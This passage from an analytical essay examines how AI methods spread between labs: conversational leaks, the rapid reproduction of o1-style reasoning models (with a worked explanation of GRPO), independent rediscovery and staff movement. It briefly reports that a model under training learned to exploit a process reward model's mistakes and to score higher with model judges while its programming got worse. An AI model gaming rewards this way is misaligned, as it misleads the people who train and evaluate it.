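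Some of these conversations may be elicitation, which the RAND report describes as steering a friendly discussion so that the other person reveals a secret without noticing. AI researchers are easy targets because their profession values open discussion. They may also not know which technical details their employer considers secret. A company can watch for someone copying model weights, which are huge files, but it has no comparable way to detect a secret revealed in conversation.

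The RAND finding is based on experts' judgements of how feasible each method of theft would be for attackers of different abilities, not on a count of actual leaks. The report's description of elicitation gives no case of an AI company losing an idea this way. Such cases would be hard to find, since the speaker and the employer may never realise what has happened.

Shlegeris, who talks to employees of the leading labs all the time, writes that those who work on safety usually share only what their employer would approve of, but that other researchers occasionally volunteer things that seem to be important company secrets. Shlegeris also gets "great gossip about one AI company" from friends who work at another, because some labs are good at keeping track of rumours about their competitors. Together with Chintala's tweet, this first-hand testimony is decent evidence that information passes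 between labs in conversation. It doesn't show how much of that information is correct, or how often anyone uses it.

### How much insiders know that outsiders don't

In the May 2026 post, Buck Shlegeris and Anders also try to estimate how useful access to a lab's private information is. They compare a job at a frontier lab, which comes with that access, to a crystal ball that shows everything Shlegeris would otherwise know some number of months from now. Shlegeris would find the two equally useful as sources of information if that number were about 2.5.

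The figure is a guess, though it is close to the median answer from the lab employees Shlegeris asked. It rests partly on cases where insiders knew something first. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which are rules for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text, before DeepMind published them in 2022. OpenAI released o1 ten months after the first reports of Q*. But labs now release most models soon after finishing them, and employees of one lab have to wait for news of the others like everyone else. DeepSeek-V3 also surprised people inside the US labs.

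Shlegeris's estimate of 2.5 months concerns how much inside information would help with making AI safe, not how long methods take to spread. For that purpose, he ranked algorithms and model designs as the least important kind of information, below knowledge of how labs train their models to behave well and how the labs respond to problems. An engineer trying to reproduce a rival's training run would rank these differently and might put a much higher value on a few months' access.

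Shlegeris already hears a good deal of gossip, so the 2.5 months cover only what an insider knows beyond the rumours. Being inside would be a larger advantage for someone without such contacts. The small gap between open and closed models, which is part of the argument that labs have few important secrets, is a poor guide to how far behind the open labs' methods are. Developers probably trained many open models on the outputs of closed ones, as Buck and Anders acknowledge in a footnote.

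Buck and Anders don't expect the figure to stay the same. They think competition will shrink the insiders' advantage in the near term, because it keeps labs from holding back a good model for long. If one lab pulled clearly ahead, for instance by using its own AI systems to speed up its research, it would have less reason to release its models, and they warn that the gossip might stop too.

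## Learning from a released product: reasoning models after o1

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it published the model's scores but not the training method. Other labs released similar models within two to five months. One of them, DeepSeek, also published a recipe that anyone with enough compute could follow.

### What OpenAI showed and what it kept back

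The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gave results for o1-preview and for a stronger version, o1, that was not yet available.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a US school mathematics contest (% solved in one attempt) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions (% correct) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

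OpenAI also published two plots of o1's accuracy on AIME. One showed accuracy rising steadily with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising with the compute used for answering. Both plots used a logarithmic scale for compute, and neither gave the actual amounts. The plots may have been more useful than the scores to a rival deciding what to fund, because they suggested that the method would keep improving with more compute.

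Readers could also see a few complete examples of o1-preview's reasoning. OpenAI pointed out that the model had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and switch to another approach when the first wasn't working. In ordinary use, however, people saw only a model-written summary of the reasoning. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the full text, including user experience, the chance to monitor the model's unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation, and "competitive advantage".

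OpenAI did not disclose the learning algorithm, how it calculated rewards, the training problems, the size of the model or the compute it had used.

### What outsiders could work out

Some people had a good idea of the method within minutes. Van Doorn, Topaz and Rute (2024) discussed o1 on the day it was announced, in an online forum for mathematicians who use proof-checking software. Seven minutes after the first message, Rute compared o1 to theorem-proving systems, which combine search with "self-improvement via reinforcement learning". He was right about the reinforcement learning, but his mention of search fits the tree-search theory that later misled other labs.

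ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested o1 and concluded that it used step-by-step reasoning both in training and in answering. Three OpenAI researchers gave further hints on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, where they discussed chains of thought, backtracking and the benefits of longer thinking.

Rivals learned a good deal from OpenAI's statements as well as from the product. Someone using o1 could tell that it took longer over hard problems, but not that OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning. A company that launches a product has to explain why customers should want it, and OpenAI's explanation revealed its general approach.

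### How reinforcement learning with checkable rewards works

OpenAI has not described its training in enough detail to explain it step by step, but DeepSeek has in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek starts with a base model and a large set of questions whose answers a program can check. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the correct one. For a programming problem, it runs tests on the model's code.

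The model first writes several answers to the same question, each with its own reasoning. The program gives each answer a reward, r, of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A second reward, with the same weight, depends only on whether the model has put its reasoning and its answer in the right places. Neither reward depends on how good the reasoning is. The example below leaves out the second reward.

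The program then works out how much better or worse each answer did than the others in its group. DeepSeek calls this the advantage, A:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is also 0.5 because every reward is 0.5 away from the mean. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

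Finally, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the other answers less likely. It limits the size of each change so that the model doesn't drift too far at once. The process then repeats with new questions. Reasoning habits that tend to produce correct answers, such as checking a result, become more common because answers that contain them earn more reward.

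If only one of the four answers is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73, and a rare success changes the model more than a common one. If all four are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A lab therefore needs questions that its model can sometimes solve, and a base model good enough to solve some hard ones.

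DeepSeek calls this algorithm group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as big as the model itself, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will get. This is hard to predict when the model may revise its approach halfway through. GRPO avoids the problem by comparing finished answers. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well. GRPO made training cheaper and easier, but a lab that didn't know about it could probably have managed with PPO.

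### The parts that were already public

DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, in a paper on a mathematics model called DeepSeekMath. In 2022, STaR had already trained a model on its own successful reasoning. Researchers had also found by then that models solve more problems when prompted to think step by step.

In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, released Tülu 3, a family of models with a fully public training recipe. One stage of the recipe rewarded the model only when a program confirmed that its answer was correct. The institute called this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", a name that other researchers soon adopted. Tülu 3 came out after o1-preview, so it doesn't show that the whole method was public before then, but it gave other labs an open example two months before DeepSeek's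 paper.

Before o1, the public literature had not shown that these parts would produce such large gains when applied to a strong model with a lot of compute. It also contained many rival ideas, including tree search and rewards for each step of the reasoning, and a lab that read everything would still not have known which to spend most of its budget on. The o1 announcement narrowed the choice to some form of reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but labs could still guess wrong about the rest.

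### The models that followed

| Released | Model | Developer | Delay after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 2 months |
| November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 2½ months |
| December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 3 months |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4 months |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 4 months |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 5 months |
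| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 5 months |

The first followers had reproduced the behaviour but not the full range of abilities. In DeepSeek's tests, QwQ-32B-Preview solved 50 per cent of the AIME mathematics problems, slightly more than OpenAI had reported for o1-preview. But on the science questions in GPQA Diamond it scored 54.5 per cent, almost 19 points below o1-preview, perhaps because a small model stores fewer facts.

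DeepSeek-R1 came much closer to o1. It solved 79.8 per cent of the AIME problems, compared with 79.2 for the December version of o1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. R1 still scored lower than o1 on GPQA Diamond (71.5 per cent against 75.7) and much lower on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge (30 against 47). On the 2025 AIME, whose problems were newer than R1's training data, R1 solved 75 per cent and o1 solved 80.

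Moonshot published its Kimi k1.5 paper hours after DeepSeek's, on the day of President Trump's inauguration, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*. The model was not yet available to the public. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained it on text and images with reinforcement learning. *Scaling RL with LLMs*, a summary of the paper, explains that the model scored 77.5 on AIME and, like R1, used neither tree search nor a second network to predict rewards.

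The timing makes it very unlikely that either company learned the method from the other's paper. They may have exchanged ideas in other ways, since Chinese researchers also talk to each other and change jobs. Either way, two companies with much less compute than OpenAI had found similar, fairly simple methods within about four months of seeing o1-preview. One difference was that Moonshot fine-tuned its model on examples of long reasoning before it began reinforcement learning, whereas DeepSeek also trained a version without them. Moonshot then added a second round of reinforcement learning to shorten the answers, which cut their average length on AIME by about 20 per cent, according to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*.

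A release date shows only the latest time by which a lab had the method working. Epoch AI reports hearing by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. No named person or document supports this, though Epoch AI finds it plausible. If this is true, Anthropic had the method for about five months before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its place at the bottom of the table has little to do with how fast it learned. Labs may delay a release to train a bigger model, run safety tests or build the method into an existing product.

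DeepSeek learned how to train a reasoning model much faster than it could match the best one. OpenAI announced o3, a stronger reasoning model, in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek didn't match o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index until December 2025.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek began by training R1-Zero from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of good reasoning. It instructed the model only to write its reasoning before its answer. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total.

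R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. When DeepSeek had it answer each problem 16 times and took the most common answer, the model scored 86.7 per cent. Its answers became much longer during training, although nothing in the reward directly favoured length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times more common. Some of the improvement came after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to about 65,000 tokens.

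DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, before reinforcement learning. The training data also included web pages that contained answers from OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning probably made the model use abilities it already partly had.

DeepSeek tested this with Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model from August 2024, which came out before o1 and so could not have been trained on its reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. The method therefore worked without o1's outputs, at least on a model that specialised in mathematics.

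R1-Zero was not a good product. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek alternated between fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning:

| Stage | AIME 2024 (%) | Following instructions (IF-Eval, %) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 74.0 | 72.0 |
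| Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them not about reasoning | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 |

The first training stage made the model more useful but much worse at mathematics, and it took two more stages to recover R1-Zero's abilities. For the general requests in the last stage, DeepSeek had to use other models to judge the answers, because no program can check whether an essay is good. It did this for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because in a longer run the model had scored higher with the judges while getting worse at programming.

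### The approaches that failed

DeepSeek also described what hadn't worked, which can save other labs a lot of compute. One failure was the process reward model, a network that grades each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek found it hard to define what counts as a step and harder to tell whether a step was right. Human graders were too slow, and automatic ones weren't accurate enough. The model being trained also learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

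Tree search had different problems. A chess position allows a limited number of moves, but a text can continue in far more ways. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could go from each point, which tended to trap the model in mediocre solutions. The search also needed a second network to score partial answers, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough one. DeepSeek added that its failures did not prove that either approach was hopeless.

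DeepSeek's failures with small models may have been the most useful to know about. It first tried reinforcement learning on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved much on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more. A lab that tested the idea on a small general-purpose model could easily have concluded that it didn't work and given up.

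### Compute and cost

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total and o1 about 4 × 10²⁵. It calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate" because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute to add reasoning. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek used about a tenth of the compute to reach similar scores in mathematics.

Nearly all of the compute in both estimates went into the base models, so the comparison is mostly between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. It does not show that DeepSeek's way of teaching reasoning was ten times more efficient. OpenAI may have used more or less compute than DeepSeek for the reinforcement learning.

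DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was cheap compared with pretraining. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, and the whole project took 147,000. At $2 an hour, the total comes to $294,000, about 5 per cent of what DeepSeek spent on the final training run for the base model. This figure excludes earlier experiments, including those on a 30-billion-parameter model that gave DeepSeek the confidence to try the method at full size.

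The low cost helps explain why reasoning models spread so much faster than mixture-of-experts had. A lab had to risk a whole pretraining run to try mixture-of-experts. To build a reasoning model, it could take a model it had already trained, spend a few weeks on reinforcement learning, and still have the old model if the experiment failed. But the lab needed a strong base model first, and DeepSeek had finished V3 only shortly before R1.

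### What DeepSeek added in September 2025

On 17 September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek disclosed the $294,000 cost for the first time in the supplementary material. After comments from the referees, it also said more about its training data and safety tests, and toned down language that made the model sound human. Other labs could now see roughly how much material the method needed, since the reinforcement learning had used about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles.

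The referees also asked whether R1 had learned from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's researchers suspected, according to media reports in January. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek answered that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, could not rule it out completely, but thought that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 had shown that the recipe was good enough without OpenAI's data. o1's full reasoning would also have been hard to copy directly, because OpenAI had hidden it.

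Another referee, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, said that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. DeepSeek disclosed its method but released only samples of its training data.

### How quickly others reused the recipe

Researchers began building on R1 before the Nature version appeared. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (May 2025), a paper on a different way of training reasoning models, cites at least four projects on this kind of reinforcement learning. Logic-RL applied rule-based rewards to logic. SimpleRL-Zoo tried R1-Zero's approach, without any prior examples, on a range of open base models. DAPO and VAPO were new training algorithms, and DAPO's team released its whole system as open source. All four appeared within four months of R1.

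Small models were soon part of this work too. *RLVE* (2025) cites DeepScaleR, whose developers reported beating o1-preview in mathematics with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. They had a head start because they began with a model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs. A model of that size would know far less than o1-preview about most other subjects.

By September 2025 Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, thought that almost all of the year's work on reinforcement learning for language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". Tunstall said that researchers were extending the method beyond mathematics and programming. Nobody can say how much of this work would have happened without R1. OpenAI's o1 had already drawn attention to the subject, and the company Synthesis AI wrote on its blog that there had been "plenty of attempts to replicate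 o1" before R1.

Publication seems to have allowed more groups to work on reasoning models. The developers in the table of reasoning models were all well-funded companies with strong models of their own, and they had to work out the details OpenAI kept secret by experiment. Once DeepSeek had published its algorithm, rewards, settings and failures along with the weights, a university group could start from a working method. OpenAI's secrecy may therefore have held back smaller groups more than it held back its main competitors.

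### Counting from discovery

The delays in the table start with the o1-preview announcement, but OpenAI had the idea long before that. Counting from the first reports about Q* in November 2023, as Buck and Anders do, gives much longer delays:

| Model | After the announcement | After November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | 2 months | 12 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | 14 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 months | 15 months |

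Even if Anthropic did reproduce the method in two weeks, it was still more than ten months behind OpenAI. About 70 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's lag behind OpenAI had passed before OpenAI announced anything.

These longer delays are rough estimates. In November 2023 OpenAI may have had only an early version that solved school mathematics, and may have found important parts of the method over the following months. If so, its lead in the finished method was shorter than the table suggests. The lead could also have been longer, because the research must have begun before anyone outside OpenAI heard of it.

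It is also unclear when the followers started. DeepSeek's description of its experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B could mean that it ran the experiment before o1-preview came out, which would make the reinforcement learning partly its own discovery. It could also mean only that the model was older than o1-preview. The second reading fits better with DeepSeek's stated purpose of using a model that had not been trained on another model's long reasoning. Either way, DeepSeek had been working on reinforcement learning for mathematics since at least February 2024, so it had much less to learn in September than a lab starting from scratch.

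## Independent rediscovery, with test-time compute as the example

DeepSeek may have been well on the way to a reasoning model before OpenAI announced its first, o1. Labs read the same papers, work on the same problems and use similar chips, so one lab can arrive at a leading lab's idea without a leak. Nobody knows how often this happens, because labs rarely publish dated records of their research. The best-documented example is test-time compute, the compute a model uses when it answers. Several groups discovered its benefits before o1, though few worked in complete isolation.

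### Multiple discovery

Sociologists use the word "multiple" for a discovery that several people make independently. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 of them in 1922. Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He also proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples. One piece of evidence is that the English scientist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished and other people later made them again, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts.

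Merton also pointed out that historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed. So we can't use a list of multiples to estimate how many capable groups have to try before one is likely to succeed. Merton warned that if funders supported only one or two groups to avoid duplication, the discovery might stop being inevitable. This matters for ideas that researchers can test only with a very large training run, since few labs can afford one.

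Researchers have since counted multiples on a larger scale, but with looser definitions. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) treated influential papers as versions of one discovery if each had displaced the same earlier paper in later citations. They concluded that breakthroughs usually come in multiples. One of their examples is the double-helix structure of DNA, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. This is a poor example of independent work, because Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results.

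*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) lists 14 features of neural networks, including attention, that different groups invented three to five times each. A stricter rule, which required the groups to work in different application areas and have no authors in common, reduced the count for attention from five to four. Meeting that rule is weak evidence of independence, because someone who works on images can still read a paper about translation.

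### From game-playing programs to language models

Programs that play board games have long used extra compute when choosing a move. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched through a huge number of possible sequences of moves before each turn. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, combined search with a neural network that learned by playing against itself.

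In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how far search can replace training. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. On the 9 × 9 board, Jones let saved versions of the networks examine between 1 and 512 positions before each move. With ten times as much training compute, a network needed about one-fifteenth as much compute per move to play equally well. All the training took about 500 GPU-hours, so a single researcher with rented machines could discover the trade-off.

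Jones was not isolated from the big labs, however. The paper credits Jared Kaplan, the lead author of OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, in a footnote for suggesting this part of the work. Jones also thanked Jacob Hilton, who six months later co-authored OpenAI's first paper on the same theme for language models.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a model write 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem. A second model, the verifier, estimated how likely each solution was to be correct, and the system returned the highest-scoring one. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. In a section headed "Test Time Compute", they reported that accuracy rose with up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall, apparently because a larger set was more likely to include a wrong solution that the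 verifier scored highly.

A month earlier, a group at Peking University and Huawei had published much the same idea. In *Generate & Rank*, Shen, Yin and colleagues (2021) trained one model to both write and rank candidate formulas for a problem. On a Chinese set of problems, the model got 85.4 per cent right, against 80.8 per cent without the ranking.

This is probably a real case of independent discovery. OpenAI cited the Chinese paper as concurrent work, and a month would have been very little time to collect 8,500 new problems, train the models and write up the results. The designs also differ, since OpenAI used separate models for writing and checking solutions, and its solutions were in ordinary language instead of formulas. But the general idea was already public. OpenAI's paper also cites a 2020 storytelling system that wrote several continuations and ranked them.

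### The papers of 2024

Two groups returned to the subject in the summer of 2024, shortly before OpenAI announced o1-preview in September. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, simply let a model try each problem many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 250 succeeds is 92 per cent. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 per cent with one attempt.

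The gain depends on being able to recognise a correct answer, which the benchmark's tests do for software. On a set of mathematics problems, a small Llama model found the right answer at least once for 82.9 per cent of problems with 100 attempts at each, and for 98.4 per cent with 10,000. But when the researchers picked one answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the extra attempts raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, to about 41 per cent.

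Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked how best to spend a fixed amount of compute on an answer. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 model on 500 competition mathematics problems, sorted into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them, and chose the best strategy for each level. Having the model revise one answer repeatedly often helped on easy problems, while exploring several approaches and using a verifier to choose among them worked better on harder ones.

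Choosing the strategy in this way was more than four times as efficient as always writing many answers and picking the best. The extra compute let the small model beat one 14 times larger on problems the small model could sometimes solve, but it helped very little on the hardest problems. The efficiency figure somewhat overstates the gain because it leaves out the compute used to judge each problem's difficulty, for which the researchers made 2,048 attempts per problem.

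These results resembled the second of OpenAI's two o1 plots, in which accuracy rose with the compute used for answering. In the same month as Snell and colleagues, a third group published *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), which is also about using this compute efficiently. Before o1 was public, anyone who read these papers would have had good reason to expect more from test-time compute.

But none of the three groups had rediscovered o1, because none had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model to reason, as OpenAI had.

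The 2024 groups were not fully independent of each other or of OpenAI. Both Brown's and Snell's teams included researchers at Google DeepMind. Brown and colleagues cited Jones and OpenAI's verifier paper. Snell and colleagues measured difficulty with a method from Hunter Lightman's group. Lightman later worked on o1. They also tried to train their verifier on data that Lightman's group had released, but the data worked badly with their model. The rumours about Q\* were by then more than seven months old and could have encouraged interest in the subject, but there is no evidence that they influenced these papers.

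### Chinchilla

OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws suggested that making the model bigger mattered most. DeepMind revised them with the Chinchilla scaling laws, which drew on a more extensive analysis. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) summarises DeepMind's conclusion as being that, for a given amount of compute, it is better to train a smaller model on much more text. Since pretraining compute is about 6ND, a lab that makes its model four times smaller can train it on four times as much text with the same compute.

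To make this discovery, a lab only had to train models of different sizes on different amounts of text and compare their errors. It needed no new network design or software. Any lab planning to spend millions of dollars on a training run had a strong reason to make this comparison.

If Buck and Anders are right that people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew this, two of DeepMind's main competitors learned little from its paper, though it was still useful to everyone else. But the claim is second-hand and comes with no dates or documents. It also doesn't show that either company found the result itself. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and several of them had worked on the 2020 scaling laws, so both companies could have known the result from a single discovery. They could also have heard a rumour from DeepMind.

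### RoseTTAFold

The academic attempt to reproduce AlphaFold 2 is much better documented. DeepMind presented its protein predictions at a conference in late 2020 but did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. On the same day, a group led by the University of Washington published its own system, RoseTTAFold.

Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list what they had learned from DeepMind's presentation:

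- AlphaFold 2 started from the aligned sequences of related proteins, not from statistics computed from them.
- It used attention in place of convolution, which mainly relates neighbouring positions.
- It passed information back and forth between the sequences and a map of distances within the protein.
- It then refined the three-dimensional coordinates directly.
- DeepMind trained the whole system together, from the input to the final shape.

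These hints left out most of the details, so the group tried many ways of connecting the parts. Its first network had one track for sequences and one for distances, and it beat the group's earlier method, which had come second to AlphaFold 2. The researchers then added a third track for three-dimensional coordinates, which exchanged information with the other two throughout. In AlphaFold 2, the coordinates came only after the other two tracks had finished.

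RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 on a measure of how well predicted protein shapes matched the real ones, and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2, according to figures that Epoch AI read off a chart. UW Medicine wrote in *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* that RoseTTAFold had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance, which is a little generous. But Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train as AlphaFold 2. DeepMind also reported using several GPUs for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold's network could make one in about ten minutes on one GPU.

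RoseTTAFold was therefore partly a rediscovery. The group learned from DeepMind's presentation which ideas to try, but worked out for itself how to combine them. The group had years of experience with the problem, so a less expert team would probably have needed more than seven months.

### How long a leader could expect to keep an idea

A simple model with illustrative numbers helps show how rediscovery limits a lead. Suppose a leader keeps an idea completely secret, and each of four rivals has a 1-in-24 chance of finding it in any month, regardless of how long it has been looking or what the others have found. Each rival would then take 24 months on average to find the idea.

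Together the four rivals have a chance of about 4 in 24 per month, so the average wait for the first discovery is 24/4 = 6 months. Three rivals are then still looking, and the average wait for the next is 24/3 = 8 months. The last two waits are 12 and 24 months. The average time until all four have the idea is:

24 × (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 50 months

The leader therefore has the idea to itself for much less time than any particular rival needs to find it. With eight such rivals, its time alone would fall to 3 months. But a government that wants to keep the idea from one particular country might have much longer if only one of the four rivals is there.

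The model's weakest assumption is that the rivals are independent. In reality they read the same papers. If all four are missing the same piece of knowledge, a single publication may let them all find the idea within a few weeks of each other. In the extreme case they all find it at exactly the same time:

| | Independent rivals (months) | Rivals who find it together (months) |
|---|---|---|
| First rival has the idea | 6 | 24 |
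| Second | 14 | 24 |
| Third | 26 | 24 |
| Fourth | 50 | 24 |

If each rival still takes 24 months on average to find the idea, shared literature delays the first rival's discovery, so the leader has the idea to itself for longer, but it also brings the last rival's discovery forward. A useful new paper would also shorten the average, so the leader could still lose its advantage sooner.

If researchers made discoveries independently and at similar rates, the number of times people made each discovery would follow a Poisson distribution, in which very high counts are rare. Li and colleagues found many more high counts than that in four datasets, including 264 cases from Merton and 1,434 from the psychologist Dean Simonton. They took this as evidence that discoveries are not independent. But some ideas are easier to find than others, and this difference would produce high counts even if researchers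 never influenced each other.

### Telling rediscovery from quiet copying

The best evidence of rediscovery is dated internal work, such as experiment logs or code, from before the leader revealed anything. DeepSeek's GRPO paper comes close because it came out before o1-preview, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek would have used GRPO to build R1 without seeing o1.

Reaching the same result by a different route is also good evidence of independent rediscovery. RoseTTAFold's third track shows that its developers did more than follow DeepMind's outline. But a lab that copied an idea may also change the details to suit its own chips and software. Shared precursors make it plausible that two labs could have reached the same idea separately, but they are weaker evidence still, because a lab that copied the idea would have read the same papers.

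Even in published science, similar papers are often not independent discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) examined 80 papers that its citation method had picked out. It classified 34 as independent discoveries because their authors mentioned the competing work. Another 30 came from authors who had spread the same finding over more than one paper.

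Frontier labs publish much less than academics, so outsiders usually have no such acknowledgements to go by. For example, Anthropic is rumoured to have reproduced reasoning models in two weeks. That speed would be easier to explain if Anthropic had already been working on something similar, but only its internal records could show whether it had.

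## Staff who change employers

A lab that hires a researcher from a rival can avoid rediscovering some of what the rival has learned. The new employee knows which ideas worked at the old lab and which failed, and knowing the failures is often just as useful. Such hiring is usually legal, even between direct competitors or across borders. The former employer can do little unless it can show that someone took documents or code, or passed on a specific secret.

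### What people know that papers leave out

A paper on a language model usually describes the final design and the settings of the final training run. It rarely covers the months of failed experiments before that run, or what the engineers did when the error jumped halfway through. Someone who has worked on a few large runs has a sense of which jumps will pass and which require going back to an earlier saved version. Someone who already knew good settings could also have spared DeepSeek the careful tuning that PPO needed to come close to GRPO.

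*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the classic study of such tacit knowledge, traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 and announced it two years later. The laser was inexpensive, at £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. Laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and staff moves. Of the 12 main transfers of know-how that Collins mapped, four involved people moving for a long period.

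In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins explained one reason for the failures. Builders who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, which slowed the electrical pulse and kept the laser from working. People who had visited another laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

The experts couldn't have written everything down, because they didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One group tried this and found it impossible. Another group filed the electrodes roughly to shape by hand, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

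Scientists sometimes withheld information deliberately. They told Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they didn't know to ask about. A researcher who changes employers has much more reason to volunteer information to the new one.

The comparison between lasers and AI is limited because engineers can copy software exactly, which is why BERT spread so fast once Google had released working code. Tacit knowledge matters more when a lab keeps its training code and experiment records private, but a capable follower can still rebuild that knowledge through its own experiments. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building an improved version of the laser.

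### Moves between Western companies

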